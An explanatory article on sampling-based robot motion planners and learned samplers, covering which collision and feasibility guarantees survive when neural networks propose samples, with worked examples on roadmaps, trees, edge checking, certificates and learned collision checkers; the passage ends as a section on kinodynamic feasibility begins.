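# Learned samplers inside classical motion planners: what stays guaranteed about collisions and feasibility

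## What does a motion planner do, and where does the learned sampler go?

A motion planner is a program that finds a path for a robot, such as a factory arm, a driverless car or a small drone, from one placement to another without hitting anything. Since the 1990s, a leading family of planners has worked by sampling: they draw random candidate placements, throw out the ones that collide with something, and join up the rest until a chain of short motions links the start to the goal. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks on old solutions to supply the candidates, so that fewer have to be thrown out. Such a network is called a learned sampler, and its effect on the planner's guarantees depends on which step of the algorithm it takes over.

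### Configuration space

The planner searches the robot's configuration space rather than the room itself. Each point in this space fixes the position of every part of the robot, so the robot becomes a single point and the obstacles become regions that point must avoid. An arm with seven joints has a seven-dimensional configuration space, with one axis per joint angle. *Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (Orthey, Chamzas and Kavraki, 2023) starts its history of the field in 1979, when Tomás Lozano-Pérez introduced this idea.

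A disc-shaped robot with a radius of 0.3 m moves in a room 10 m square. A wall 0.2 m thick divides the room in two, with a single gap 1 m wide. The position of the disc's centre determines which points the disc covers, so the configuration space has two coordinates. The centre must stay at least 0.3 m from the wall, which is equivalent to shrinking the robot to a point and thickening the wall by 0.3 m on every side. The 1 m gap then becomes a corridor only 0.4 m wide.

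The free space is the set of configurations q at which R(q), the part of the room that the robot fills, has no point in common with the obstacle region O. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition and gives the example of an L-shaped robot, which needs a third coordinate for its heading. Headings wrap around, so the robot can turn either way to reach the same final heading. In the example, turning clockwise ends in a collision, but turning counterclockwise is safe.

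A path is a continuous curve through configuration space. In *Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning*, Karaman and Frazzoli (2011) call a path collision-free if all of it lies in the free space, and feasible if it also begins at the start and ends in the goal region. Many roboticists instead use "feasible" to mean that the robot can physically perform the motion, given its motors and momentum. A path can easily be feasible in one sense but not the other.

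Clearance is the distance from a path to the nearest obstacle. *Probabilistic completeness of RRT for geometric and kinodynamic planning with forward propagation* (Kleinbort, Solovey and colleagues, 2018) defines it exactly as the largest δ such that a ball of radius δ around every point of the path stays inside the free space. In the disc robot's corridor, a path down the middle has a clearance of at most 0.2 m, and a path that touches the fattened wall has zero clearance.

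Exact planners compute the free space outright and read the path off it. They always find a path or report that there is none. But a basic version of the problem is PSPACE-hard, and nobody knows an efficient method for problems that hard. Karaman and Frazzoli judge exact planners too slow for practical use. Sampling planners query a collision checker instead of building the free space. The checker is a routine that decides whether a configuration, or a short motion between two configurations, touches an obstacle. An edge is a short motion that has passed this check and that the planner has stored. The queries take up to 90% of computation time, according to the survey *Toward Generalist Neural Motion Planners for Robotic Manipulators* (Soleymanzadeh, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2026).

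### Roadmaps and trees

The probabilistic roadmap, or PRM, works in two phases. In the construction phase, the planner draws a batch of configurations, usually uniformly, and discards those in collision. It then tries a simple connection, normally a straight line, between each pair within some radius of each other (or between each configuration and its k nearest neighbours). If the collision checker finds no collision along the connection, the planner adds it to the roadmap as an edge. In the query phase, the planner links the start and the goal to nearby points of the roadmap and runs a shortest-path search. Later queries can reuse the roadmap, which suits a factory cell where the tasks change but the obstacles stay in place.

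For the disc robot, samples fill both halves of the room almost immediately, but the roadmap stays in two pieces until an edge passes through the gap. The corridor between the two wall ends measures 0.2 m by 0.4 m, so a uniform draw over the whole room lands there about once in 1,250 tries. The average wait is shorter than that because an edge can also cross the gap with both ends outside it, if they line up. This problem has only two dimensions and one wide gap. With seven joints, the share of the space that matters can be far smaller.

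The rapidly-exploring random tree, or RRT, answers one query at a time and grows outward from the start. Each iteration goes as follows.

1. Draw a random configuration from the whole space.
2. Find the vertex of the tree nearest to it.
3. Move from that vertex towards the random configuration, by no more than a fixed step length, and call the end point the new configuration.
4. If the collision checker clears the segment, add the new configuration and the edge. Otherwise discard both.

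When a vertex lands in the goal region, following the edges back to the root gives the path. The random configuration may lie inside an obstacle, since it only sets the direction of growth and, through step 2, determines which vertex grows. Gammelli and colleagues explain that uniform draws work so well because a vertex's chance of growing is proportional to the volume of space nearer to it than to any other vertex. Vertices on the frontier have the most empty space around them, so the tree keeps growing outward. Replacing the uniform draw changes both the direction of growth and the choice of vertex, and may weaken this outward growth.

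### Planning with dynamics

Straight edges assume that the robot can set off in any direction, but a car cannot slide sideways and a quadrotor cannot stop instantly. Kinodynamic planning handles this by searching over states, which include velocities as well as positions, under an equation of motion dx/dt = f(x, u), where x is the state and u is the control, such as throttle and steering. One way to make edges is to use a steering function, which computes a motion between two given states while ignoring obstacles. Few systems have an exact steering function. *Train-Once Plan-Anywhere Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Diffusion Trees* (Hassidof, Jurgenson and Solovey, 2025) gives as examples linear systems and the Dubins car, an idealised vehicle with a limited turning circle.

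The kinodynamic RRT instead uses forward propagation, which means simulating a control to see where the robot goes. In the version that Kleinbort and colleagues analyse, the planner draws a random state and selects the nearest vertex, as before. It then randomly draws a control and a duration between zero and a fixed maximum, holds the control constant for that duration in the motion model, and records the end state. If the collision checker finds no collision along the simulated trajectory, the planner adds the end state and the edge.

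Each edge obeys the motion model because the motion model produced it. However, the planner cannot choose exactly where the edge ends, and most random controls lead to states that aren't useful. The algorithm now has two random draws, one for the state that picks the vertex and one for the control, and a network could replace either.

### Soundness, completeness and optimality

Planners come with three kinds of guarantee, and discussions of learned planners often run them together.

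Soundness means that every path the planner returns satisfies the stated constraints. It comes from the test before the "add" step in the algorithms above. Some planners, called "lazy", postpone this test to save time. Orthey and colleagues describe how these planners check the edges once they have a candidate solution, delete any that fail and continue searching, so the path they return has still passed the test.

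Probabilistic completeness means that if a path with some clearance exists, the probability that the planner fails to find one goes to zero as the number of samples grows. Asymptotic optimality means that the cost of the best path found converges to the lowest possible cost as the number of samples grows.

Soundness is independent of the other two properties. A planner that always reports failure is sound, but it never finds a path. An RRT with its collision checker switched off reaches the goal faster, but its path may pass through obstacles. The other two properties are related in one direction. A planner whose cost converges to the optimum must have found some path, but a planner can be sure of finding a path eventually and never get near the best one. Karaman and Frazzoli proved that the cost of the ordinary RRT converges, almost surely, to something worse than the optimum. Their variant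 RRT* adds a rewiring step, which looks for nearby vertices that the tree could reach at lower cost through the newest one. PRM* instead shrinks the connection radius at a carefully chosen rate as samples accumulate.

| Planner | Probabilistically complete | Asymptotically optimal |
|---|---|---|
| PRM | yes | no |
| Simplified PRM joining each sample to a fixed number k of neighbours | depends on k; no for k = 1 | no |
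| RRT | yes | no |
| PRM*, RRT* | yes | yes |

These results are for geometric planning, without dynamics. The details matter even more for trees that use dynamics. Kleinbort and colleagues recount that in 2014 Kunz and Stilman showed that one variant from the original RRT paper is not probabilistically complete.

Completeness and optimality describe a planner's behavior as the number of samples grows without bound, so they guarantee nothing after 1,000 samples or within a tenth of a second. If a problem has no solution, a probabilistically complete planner runs until its time is up. Both properties also depend on the sampler. Orthey and colleagues require the sequence of samples to be dense, meaning that it comes arbitrarily close to every point of the space. Gammelli and colleagues state the condition in terms of probability, requiring that every open region of the free space have a non-zero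 chance of receiving a sample (full support). A uniform sampler meets the condition trivially, but a trained network needs a proof that it does.

### From hand-made biases to learned samplers

Researchers used non-uniform sampling long before they had neural networks to guide it. Much of the work that Orthey and colleagues place in the 2000s consists of hand-designed biases. Gaussian sampling, for example, draws two points close together and accepts a sample only if exactly one of them is in collision, so the accepted samples cluster along obstacle boundaries. Other samplers instead favour the medial axis, the set of points as far as possible from the obstacles on either side.

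*Learning Implicit Sampling Distributions for Motion Planning* (Zhang, Huh and Lee, 2018) describes two more rules that oppose each other. Dynamic-Domain RRT rejects samples too far from the tree, on the grounds that a sample on the far side of an obstacle will only produce a collision. BallTree rejects samples too close to the tree because they explore nothing new. Each rule suits some environments, but Zhang and colleagues warn that using one in the wrong environment can make planning much slower. Informed RRT* has a firmer basis because it restricts samples to the ellipsoid of points that could still shorten the current path, though this cannot help until the planner has found a path.

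Researchers then began learning the bias from earlier problems. Zucker and colleagues did this in 2008 with reinforcement learning on a workspace divided into cells, and in 2017 Lehner and Albu-Schäffer fitted mixtures of Gaussians to configurations from old solutions. Ichter, Harrison and Pavone (2018), in *Learning Sampling Distributions for Robot Motion Planning*, considered such mixtures too restrictive and trained a conditional variational autoencoder instead. Later groups tried most of the generative models that became popular, and new papers in 2025 and 2026 mostly used diffusion and flow matching.

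### How a network turns noise into a sample

When the planner runs any of the three kinds of model, it gives the model random noise and a description y of the planning problem. The description typically contains the start, the goal and the obstacles, often as an occupancy grid (an array of cells marked full or empty). The planner can get another sample for the same problem by keeping y and drawing new noise.

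A conditional variational autoencoder consists of two networks, an encoder and a decoder. In training, the encoder takes a state x from a known good path, together with y, and outputs the mean μ and covariance Σ of a Gaussian over a short vector z. The decoder f takes a z drawn from that Gaussian, again with y, and outputs a reconstruction of x. Training minimises ‖x − f(z, y)‖² + β·KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)). The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second, weighted by β, penalises the difference between the encoder's Gaussian and the standard one. Because of the second term, the planner does not need the encoder after training. It can draw z from the standard Gaussian and pass it through the decoder once with y to get a state that resembles those on good paths for this problem. Ichter and colleagues report generating thousands of samples in a few milliseconds.

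Training a diffusion model starts with an example, which can be a single state but is more often a sequence of controls or a whole trajectory written as one long vector. The training procedure adds Gaussian noise to the example in stages until only noise is left, and the network learns to predict the added noise from the noisy version, the stage and y. To generate a sample, the planner starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step. This suits planning because good trajectories come in separate groups. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, the average of the two routes goes through the obstacle, and a diffusion model can represent both routes without averaging them. Some designs also use guidance, which pushes the sample away from obstacles during denoising. Hassidof and colleagues point out that this reduces collisions but doesn't rule them out.

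Flow matching replaces the staged denoising with an ordinary differential equation, dx/dt = v(x, t, y), in which the network supplies the velocity v. Training usually takes a noise vector x₀ and an example x₁, picks a point on the straight line between them, and teaches the network to output x₁ − x₀ there. To generate a sample, the planner starts from noise at t = 0 and follows the velocity until t = 1. *UniConFlow* (2025) gives numerical stability and faster inference as reasons to prefer this to diffusion. Speed matters because one planning query can call the network hundreds of times. *BridgeFlow* (2026) also treats iterative denoising as the bottleneck of diffusion planners, and cites FlowMP, which substitutes flow matching into an existing diffusion planner, as an example of the remedy. *BridgeFlow* also argues that plain flow matching starts from Gaussian noise unrelated to the task,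 which produces strongly curved flows that are inefficient to follow.

### Where the network goes

The smallest change to a PRM or an RRT is to replace its random draw of states with samples from the network and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Ichter and colleagues use mixture sampling, drawing a share λ of the samples from the network and the rest uniformly. MPNet, a planner covered in the survey by Soleymanzadeh and colleagues, gets its randomness from dropout, which randomly disables units in the network. Engineers normally use dropout only in training, but MPNet leaves it on while planning so that the same inputs give varied samples.

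Zhang and colleagues keep the uniform sampler and add a learned filter after it, which accepts or rejects each sample with some probability. They train the filter by reinforcement learning, with penalties that reflect the planner's computation, such as collision checks and tree size. The filter helps because drawing a sample takes much less computation than checking one. On a robot arm, the filter learned roughly the opposite of the medial-axis rule. It was more likely to reject samples whose joints were far from any obstacle, since these did little to advance the search.

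In a kinodynamic tree, the network can propose controls. DiTree, a planner by Hassidof and colleagues, selects a vertex in the usual way, then samples a whole sequence of controls from a diffusion or flow model. The model's inputs are the state at that vertex, a target state and the nearby obstacles. The planner simulates the sequence and checks the result like any other edge.

The network can also propose the entire trajectory without building a tree. *Flow Motion Policy* (2026) does this for robot arms. Its flow matching model takes the start, the goal and an observation of the scene, and generates the path in chunks of joint movements. Each run gives a different path, so the planner can draw N paths and keep the best. *BridgeFlow* instead generates the trajectory as a whole, because errors compound when a path is built piece by piece.

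Other systems use a classical optimiser to correct the network's output. In *Primitive-based Truncated Diffusion for Efficient Trajectory Generation of Differential Drive Mobile Manipulators* (2026), a diffusion model produces paths for a wheeled base carrying an arm, and a model-based optimiser refines them into trajectories that respect obstacles and dynamics. The diffusion model starts denoising from a simple motion primitive instead of pure noise. Soleymanzadeh and colleagues list local minima among the main weaknesses of such optimisers. The result therefore depends heavily on the initial path, and the optimiser may be unable to correct a bad one.

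Networks are also used in parts of the planner other than the sampler. *Search-Informed MPPI for Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Monte Carlo Tree Expansion* (2026) cites RL-RRT, which learns the steering between states. Soleymanzadeh and colleagues describe learned collision checkers that run while the tree grows and leave the final path to an exact geometric check. In *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026), the propagator is a network. The tree grows in a learned latent space, and each new vertex is a prediction of what an action would do. If that prediction is bad, it still enters the tree and the search builds on it, whereas a bad proposal from a learned sampler just wastes some time, provided the simulator and collision checker work.

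## Is a returned path free of collisions whatever the network proposes?

A returned path is free of collisions whatever the network proposes, as long as the planner checks every edge of the path and the check never passes an edge that collides. The proof is short and doesn't involve the sampler. The second condition is harder to meet than it looks, because most planners test only a limited number of configurations along each edge. If the checker passes some edges that collide, the quality of the network's proposals affects whether the returned path is safe.

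### The soundness argument

The RRT can take its random configurations from any program, whether that is a well-trained network, an untrained one, or one designed to cause a crash. We can prove by induction that all the edges in the tree are free of collisions after every iteration.

1. Before the first iteration, the tree holds the start configuration and no edges. The claim is true, provided that the start itself is free.
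2. Suppose the claim is true after k iterations. In the next one, the planner either discards the candidate, which leaves the tree as it was, or adds one edge that has passed the collision checker. If the checker passes only free edges, the claim is still true.

To return a path, the planner follows edges of the tree from the goal region back to the start. Every edge in the tree is collision-free, so the whole path is too, regardless of how the candidates were generated. A bad network makes the planner discard more candidates. In the worst case, the planner runs out of time and reports failure, but it still doesn't return a path that collides.

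The same argument covers a network that proposes controls. In DiTree, the diffusion model may draw new controls several times while the planner simulates a single long edge, each time with an updated view of the nearby obstacles. The proof still holds because the planner checks the simulated trajectory before adding it to the tree. Guidance during denoising does not guarantee a collision-free trajectory, and Hassidof and colleagues add that a later refinement step does not either. A guided diffusion planner could have the same guarantee if it checked the finished trajectory and reported failure when the check failed. However, one collision would make it reject the whole trajectory, while a tree planner would lose only one edge.

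Lazy planners need a small change to the proof. *On Delaying Collision Checking in PRM Planning*, by Sánchez and Latombe, describes a planner that grows one tree from the start and another from the goal and postpones the collision tests. Some edges in these trees may collide during the search, so the proof can't assume that every edge is collision-free. It only has to cover the edges in the returned path, which the planner tests before returning it.

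### How the premises can fail

The proof assumes that the checker is exact, the map is correct, the planner returns only paths it has checked, and nothing changes a path after the check. The map must be correct because the checker compares the robot only with the obstacles as the map shows them. A later section covers errors in the map and in following the path.

Changes made to a path after the collision check can introduce collisions, and they are easy to overlook. Many systems shorten or smooth the planner's path, since paths made of random samples tend to zigzag. A path down the middle of the disc robot's corridor has 0.2 m to spare on each side. If smoothing moves part of it sideways by more than that, the robot may hit the wall, even though every original edge passed the check. The remedy is to check each smoothed piece as a new edge. Software that runs after the planner can cause the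 same problem. In the robot experiments reported in *Towards Generalizable Motion Planning* (Ghafarian Tamizi, 2025), the arm manufacturer's programming interface turns the planned waypoints into a timed trajectory. The planner has checked straight segments between the waypoints, so its guarantee does not cover any rounding of corners at this stage.

An unchecked fallback is a rule such as "if there is no path after 100 ms, send the network's best guess". It runs only on hard problems, where the network's guess is least likely to be good. The system would still pass most tests, because the fallback never runs on easy problems.

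Ghafarian Tamizi's own planner, PPCNet, keeps the guarantee by checking the whole path and using a classical planner as a fallback. One network proposes the next waypoint, and a second estimates the probability that the segment leading there is free of collisions. PPCNet accepts the segment if this estimate is above 0.8. When the path reaches the goal, a geometric collision checker tests all of it. If some segments fail, a classical planner (a two-tree RRT) looks for a way around each of them, and if it cannot find one, PPCNet reports failure. On 500 random pick-and-place problems with a UR5 arm and a bin, PPCNet took 0.093 s on average and the classical planner alone took 0.701 s. The classical planner solved all of the problems and PPCNet solved 93.4%, partly because PPCNet gives up on a problem after 300 ms.

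So PPCNet's two networks can be wrong without making the returned path unsafe. But the path is only as safe as the geometric checker is accurate, and the first premise still has to hold.

### What a sampled check can miss

A geometry library can check within microseconds whether any part of a stationary robot overlaps an obstacle in a single configuration. An edge contains infinitely many configurations, so the planner cannot test them all this way. Planners commonly test configurations spaced a chosen step size apart along the edge. LaValle (2020) notes in *Checking a Path Segment*, a section of a planning textbook, that engineers often find the step size by experiment. Too small a step wastes time, while too large a step can miss a collision with a thin obstacle.

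Suppose an arm with a reach of 1 m turns about its base, and the planner checks for collisions every 0.1 rad, the resolution Ghafarian Tamizi sets for the two-tree RRT. The gripper moves 10 cm between checks. If the gripper is 4 cm wide and a rod in its path is 2 cm thick, they overlap only while their centres are within 3 cm of each other, which is 6 cm of the gripper's travel. The planner therefore misses the collision 40% of the time if the rod is placed at random. Halving the step to 5 cm would always catch this rod, but a gripper can also clip the corner of a box for a few millimetres, and no fixed step is small enough to catch every such collision.

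With a checker of this kind, the induction proves something weaker, namely that every tested configuration on the returned path is free.

### Bounding the motion between tests

A planner can show that a whole edge is collision-free by measuring distances at its two ends. Let d₁ be the distance in the room between the robot and the nearest obstacle at one end, and d₂ the same distance at the other. If every point of the robot travels less than d₁ + d₂ along the edge, the edge is free. A point that touched an obstacle on the way would have to travel at least d₁ to reach it and at least d₂ from there to the end of the edge, so its path would be at least d₁ + d₂ long.

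To use the rule, the planner needs an upper limit on how far any point on the robot can travel. For an arm, LaValle uses the sum of rᵢ·|Δqᵢ| over all the joints, where Δqᵢ is the angle through which joint i turns and rᵢ is an upper limit on how far the arm can extend from that joint. For example, an arm with a reach of 1 m might have r = 1.0, 0.6 and 0.25 m for its shoulder, elbow and wrist. If these joints turn by 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 rad along an edge, no point on the arm can travel more than 0.10 + 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.24 m.

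- If the clearances at the ends are 0.15 m and 0.12 m, their sum is 0.27 m, and the edge passes after two distance measurements.
- If they are 0.08 m and 0.06 m, their sum is only 0.14 m, and the rule gives no answer. The planner then splits the edge in the middle and measures again. Suppose the clearance there is 0.07 m. On each half, no point travels more than 0.12 m, and the clearances add up to 0.15 m and 0.13 m, so both halves pass.

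If a half fails, the planner splits it again, stopping when every piece has passed or when it finds a collision. An edge that just touches an obstacle would keep it splitting forever, so the planner also needs a minimum clearance, below which it rejects the edge. With that cut-off, the method rejects some free edges but never passes one that collides.

The planner has to split an edge into more pieces in tight spaces. If the same arm has 5 mm of clearance all along the edge, each piece may involve less than 1 cm of travel, so the planner needs 32 pieces. At 1 mm it needs 128. The travel limit also often overestimates how far the arm moves. LaValle's example is a chain of 50 links, each 10 units long. When the chain is straight, the tip is 500 units from the first joint. When the chain is folded up, no point is more than 10 units from that joint, so a limit that covers every configuration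 is fifty times too large for this one. LaValle says that planners in some applications still use fixed steps because the sound methods are harder to program and often slower.

Other systems do use the rule. *ART-TEB* (2025), a planner for wheeled robots, replaces the robot's outline with a circle of radius R around it and uses the distance moved plus R times the angle turned as the travel limit. *Online Generation of Collision-Free Trajectories in Dynamic Environments* (2026) applies the arm formula to a region of configuration space. One distance measurement d then shows that a diamond-shaped "bubble", containing every configuration with Σ rᵢ·|Δqᵢ| below d, is collision-free. With d = 0.12 m, the shoulder in the example could turn by about 7 degrees on its own and the wrist by about 27. *Continuous Collision Checking* (Lamiraux, 2019) instead limits how fast any point of one body can move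 relative to another. This covers collisions between two parts of the same robot, and a limit on speed also suits edges that come from simulated controls. If a car drives at 5 m/s and its simulator records its state every 0.05 s, the car travels 0.25 m between records, so the clearances at two neighbouring records must add up to more than 0.25 m to rule out a collision between them.

These methods remove only the errors caused by gaps between tests, and other errors may be larger when obstacles move. *ColNav* (2026) compares several checkers on a robot that follows a fixed path among moving objects. The checkers predict the objects' positions by assuming constant velocity. In one scenario, a checker that covered the whole motion but used a constant safety margin missed 12.2% of collisions. A checker that tested only separate moments, but widened its margin the further ahead it predicted,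 missed almost none. Both had false alarm rates between 5% and 7%.

### Certificates for whole edges

Distance limits are weakest in tight spaces, where a planner most needs an exact answer. *Certifying Bimanual RRT Motion Plans in a Second* (Amice, Werner and Tedrake, 2023) avoids these limits by looking for a mathematical proof that an edge is collision-free.

They start from a fact about convex shapes, such as boxes and spheres: two of them are apart exactly when a flat plane fits between them. If the robot and the obstacles are made up of convex pieces, a plane for each pair of pieces that could collide proves that a single configuration is free. On an edge the pieces move, so one fixed plane may not be enough. Amice and colleagues therefore let the plane move too. They look for a vector a(t) and a number b(t), both polynomials in the time t, such that for every t from 0 to 1

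a(t)·x + b(t) > 0 for all points x of the first piece, and a(t)·x + b(t) < 0 for all points x of the second.

This condition must still hold at infinitely many moments, and two further steps turn it into one a computer can check. The positions of the pieces depend on sines and cosines of the joint angles. Replacing each angle θ by τ = tan(θ/2) turns these into ratios of polynomials, since cos θ = (1 − τ²)/(1 + τ²) and sin θ = 2τ/(1 + τ²). If τ is a polynomial in t along the edge, the position of every corner of a piece has the form f(t)/g(t), with g always positive. Multiplying through by g leaves a polynomial that must not go below zero between t = 0 and t = 1.

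The last step is to prove that the polynomial is non-negative between 0 and 1. A classical theorem says that a polynomial p of even degree has this property exactly when p(t) = λ(t) + t(1 − t)·ν(t), where λ and ν are sums of squares of polynomials and so never negative (odd degrees have a similar formula). For example, 0.1 + t − t² is negative at t = 2, but writing it as 0.1 + t(1 − t) shows that it is positive on the whole interval. Solvers can search for λ, ν and the moving plane together by semidefinite programming, a well-understood kind of convex optimisation. The theorem also limits the degrees of λ and ν, so the user only has to choose the degree of the plane. The search never certifies an edge that collides, though it may fail to certify a collision-free edge if that degree is too low.

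Amice and colleagues tested this on two arms, with 12 joints in total, reaching into a shelf. The setup had 246 pairs of pieces that could collide. They grew an RRT until it contained a complete path that the method could certify, which took 105 edges, and ran the method on every edge.

| Result for the 105 edges of the tree | Edges |
|---|---|
| Certified free | 31 |
| Not certified, and a dense search found a collision | 72 |
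| Not certified, and a dense search found no collision | 2 |

The dense search tested 100,000 evenly spaced configurations on each edge that had failed. It confirmed that the method was right to refuse all but two of those edges. The other two were probably free of collisions.

The 72 colliding edges were already in the tree, which the planner had grown by sampling 100 intermediate points per edge. Amice and colleagues do not state outright that the planner tested every point for collision, but an RRT normally does. If so, a reasonably careful check of 100 points per edge wrongly passed more than two thirds of the edges it accepted. This result comes from one tree in one very cramped shelf, and the fraction would surely be lower in open space.

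Certifying an edge took an average of 0.3 s of solver time on a laptop. That is too slow for a planner that tests thousands of edges, and Amice and colleagues do not propose certification as a full replacement for sampled checks. But the planner needs certificates only for the path it returns. Certifying that path took 1.2 s, compared with 31.5 s for the whole tree. A planner could therefore search with a fast sampled check, certify the result, and resume searching if an edge fails, as lazy planners already do.

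The method also handles curved motions. Amice and colleagues made two plans for a seven-joint arm, each with 30 cubic pieces, that were never more than 20 mm apart. One was collision-free, and the method certified all of it in 9 s. The other hit the shelves in two places, and the method certified the 28 collision-free pieces but not the two that collided. The main restriction is that the planner must use τ instead of joint angles. For a plain RRT, this only changes what counts as a straight line. But the change of variable badly distorts the space near θ = π, and motions that must also obey the robot's dynamics are harder to express in τ.

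### Why the sampler matters when the checker is imperfect

Suppose the checker passes every free edge and also passes a fraction m of the edges that collide. If a fraction c of the proposed edges collide, the share of colliding edges among those the planner accepts is

c·m / (c·m + 1 − c).

With an exact checker, m is zero, so the share is zero for any c, which is the soundness result. With m = 1%, the share depends heavily on the sampler. The last column below gives the chance that a 20-edge path contains at least one collision, assuming its edges are a random selection from the accepted ones.

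| Proposed edges that collide | Accepted edges that collide | Paths of 20 edges with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 50% | 1% | 18% |
| 90% | 8% | 82% |
| 99% | 50% | over 99% |

The checker is the same in every row, so an engineer who measured its miss rate once and then changed the sampler could go from the first row to the third without noticing. With a learned sampler, the same shift can happen even if the software doesn't change. On problems like those in its training data, few of its proposals collide, so fewer collisions get past an imperfect checker than with uniform sampling. On problems unlike its training data, most of its proposals may collide.

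A path returned by a planner is usually more likely to contain a missed collision than a random selection of edges would be. Suppose the disc robot has to get past the wall in its room, and one in a hundred of the edges the planner tries across the wall goes through the gap. A checker that misses 1% of collisions then accepts about as many edges that hit the wall as edges that go through the gap, and the first accepted edge of either kind completes the path. A planner that looks for the shortest path is even more likely to use an edge that hits the wall, because going through a wall is shorter than going around it.

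The miss rate m depends on which edges the checker tests, but the formula treats it as constant. A sampled check nearly always catches an edge that runs deep into an obstacle and often misses one that clips a corner. Short paths pass close to corners, so a network trained on short paths will propose more edges there. It can therefore both lower c and raise m. The shelf experiment suggests that m is high near obstacles. If the planner did test the 100 points, a miss rate of 1% could explain 72 colliding edges out of 105 only if more than 99% of the proposed edges collided, so a higher miss rate is more likely. A miss rate is informative only if the engineer measured it on edges from the sampler in use, for instance by recording accepted edges and testing them again with a slower, sound method.

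### Learned collision checkers

Collision checking takes up most of the planning time, so researchers have also trained networks to do it. *Neural Collision Clearance Estimator for Batched Motion Planning* (2019) introduced ClearanceNet, which estimates the distance between the robot and the nearest obstacle. ClearanceNet was 91% to 96% accurate and, on large batches, ran up to 845 times faster than GJK, a standard geometric algorithm. An RRT that used it planned up to 42% faster.

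Accuracy has improved since then, but the gap between these networks and an exact checker still matters. Kulecki and Belter (2025), in *Improving Machine Learning-Based Robot Self-Collision Checking with Input Positional Encoding*, trained networks to detect when a six-joint arm hits its own robot. With a million examples, the most accurate network was right 97.1% of the time, and the fastest was 6.6 times as fast as a standard geometry library. They point out that accuracy counts missed collisions and false alarms equally, although a missed collision is much worse for a robot.

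They also ran the geometry library on a simplified model of the robot, made of boxes, cylinders and convex hulls. It was right only 94.7% of the time, less often than the network. But a shape that encloses part of the robot can only cause false alarms, so the planner may treat some free space as blocked but won't accept a colliding path. The soundness proof therefore holds with this checker, though not with the more accurate network.

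Kulecki and Belter tested their networks on configurations drawn uniformly, half of them in collision. *Learning-Accelerated Narrow-Phase Collision Detection via Check Ordering for Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the two kinds of error separately and also includes tests on unfamiliar objects. The network predicts whether one part of an arm overlaps one obstacle. Jiang, Wang and colleagues trained it on a Panda arm, compared it with an older learned checker called Fastron, and then tested it on a UR5 arm without retraining. The first two columns of numbers below come from their results. The last two are calculated from those numbers using the formula, with 1 − c multiplied by the share of free pairs that pass.

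| Predictor and test | Collisions missed | Free pairs passed | Accepted pairs that collide, if 10% of proposals do | The same, if 90% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, Panda, obstacles from training | 2.8% | 88.0% | 0.4% | 22% |
| Network, Panda, new obstacles | 3.5% | 86.1% | 0.4% | 27% |
| Network, UR5, new obstacles | 9.3% | 82.3% | 1.2% | 50% |
| Fastron, Panda, new obstacles | 19.8% | 64.4% | 3.3% | 73% |

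The network performs well with new obstacles, but its miss rate triples on a new arm. If the planner relied on the network alone, in the worst case half of the pairs it accepted would be in collision.

Jiang and colleagues use the network only to order the exact collision tests, which still determine whether there is a collision. Before these tests, the geometry library lists the pairs of objects that are close enough to need one. It can stop testing as soon as one pair collides. If pair i collides with probability pᵢ and takes time tᵢ to test, the expected time is lowest when the pairs with the largest pᵢ/tᵢ come first. The proof swaps two neighbouring pairs and shows that the expected time falls whenever the one with the larger ratio moves forward. For example, suppose two tests take 10 µs each and their collision probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1. Testing the likelier pair first takes 10 +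 0.5 × 10 = 15 µs on average, and the other order takes 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 µs. In practice, test times vary so little that Jiang and colleagues sort by predicted probability alone.

The library still has to test every pair on the list before it passes a configuration, so a wrong prediction can slow the check but cannot let a collision through. For the same reason, the method saves no time on free configurations. It sped up collision checking by up to 37% in cluttered scenes, and with 50 obstacles it cut the average planning time of RRT-Connect, a two-tree variant of RRT, from 0.321 s to 0.251 s. This speedup is far smaller than ClearanceNet's factor of 845, but the method does not make collision checking less sound. PPCNet is in between, since its learned checker guides the whole search and the geometric checker tests only the finished path.

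A learned checker could in principle come with a guarantee. In *From Configuration-Space Clearance to Feature-Space Margin*, Tubul, Tamar and colleagues (2025) prove one for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Given an error rate ε and a confidence level, their algorithm produces a checker that, with that confidence, is wrong on a random configuration with probability at most ε. The proof relies mainly on an upper bound on the number of training examples the classifier needs for configurations at least δ away from the boundary between free space and obstacles. In d dimensions, with every coordinate scaled from 0 to 1, the leading term of the bound is about 35·(√d/δ)^(9d/4)/ε². For ε = 1% and δ = 0.1, this comes to about 53 billion examples in two dimensions and about 10²⁸ in seven. Tubul and colleagues acknowledge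 that this exponential growth makes the method impractical as it stands.

A more basic obstacle with a learned sampler is that the guarantee holds only if the configurations being checked come from the same distribution as the training examples. Suppose a checker is wrong on 1% of the configuration space, and the network spreads its samples evenly over 2% of it. If the errors all lie in that 2%, the checker is wrong on half of the network's samples, although its error rate under uniform sampling is still 1%. Some overlap between the errors and the samples is likely, because short paths run close to the boundary. The theorem does not cover the checker within δ of that boundary, so the algorithm has to assume that every answer there may be wrong.

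Tubul and colleagues suggest extending the guarantee to whole paths by combining the error probabilities of their configurations, most simply by adding them. To keep the total below 1% for a path with 1,000 tested configurations, ε would have to be 0.001%, which multiplies the number of training examples by a million. The path's configurations would also have to follow the training distribution, but the planner selected them because the checker passed them. This assumption is even less plausible for planners that use gradients. Kulecki and Belter consider it an advantage that a planner can follow a neural checker's gradients away from a collision, but an optimiser that does so moves towards whatever the network classifies as free, including configurations that are actually in collision.

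## What makes the returned motion one the robot can perform?

A motion obeys the planner's motion model if the planner produced it by simulating controls within the robot's limits, even if a network chose those controls. If the network proposes states instead, the planner still has to find controls that lead from one state to the next, and there may be none. The collision checker can't detect this, because it tests only where the robot would be, not whether any controls could take it there.

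### A car and a sharp corner

Hassidof and colleagues define the kinodynamic problem as a search for controls. The planner is given the equation of motion dx/dt = f(x, u), the start, the goal region and the set U of permitted controls, which covers limits such as maximum motor torque. It must find a duration T and a control function u(t) with values in U so that the trajectory f produces from the start stays in free space and is in the goal region at time T.

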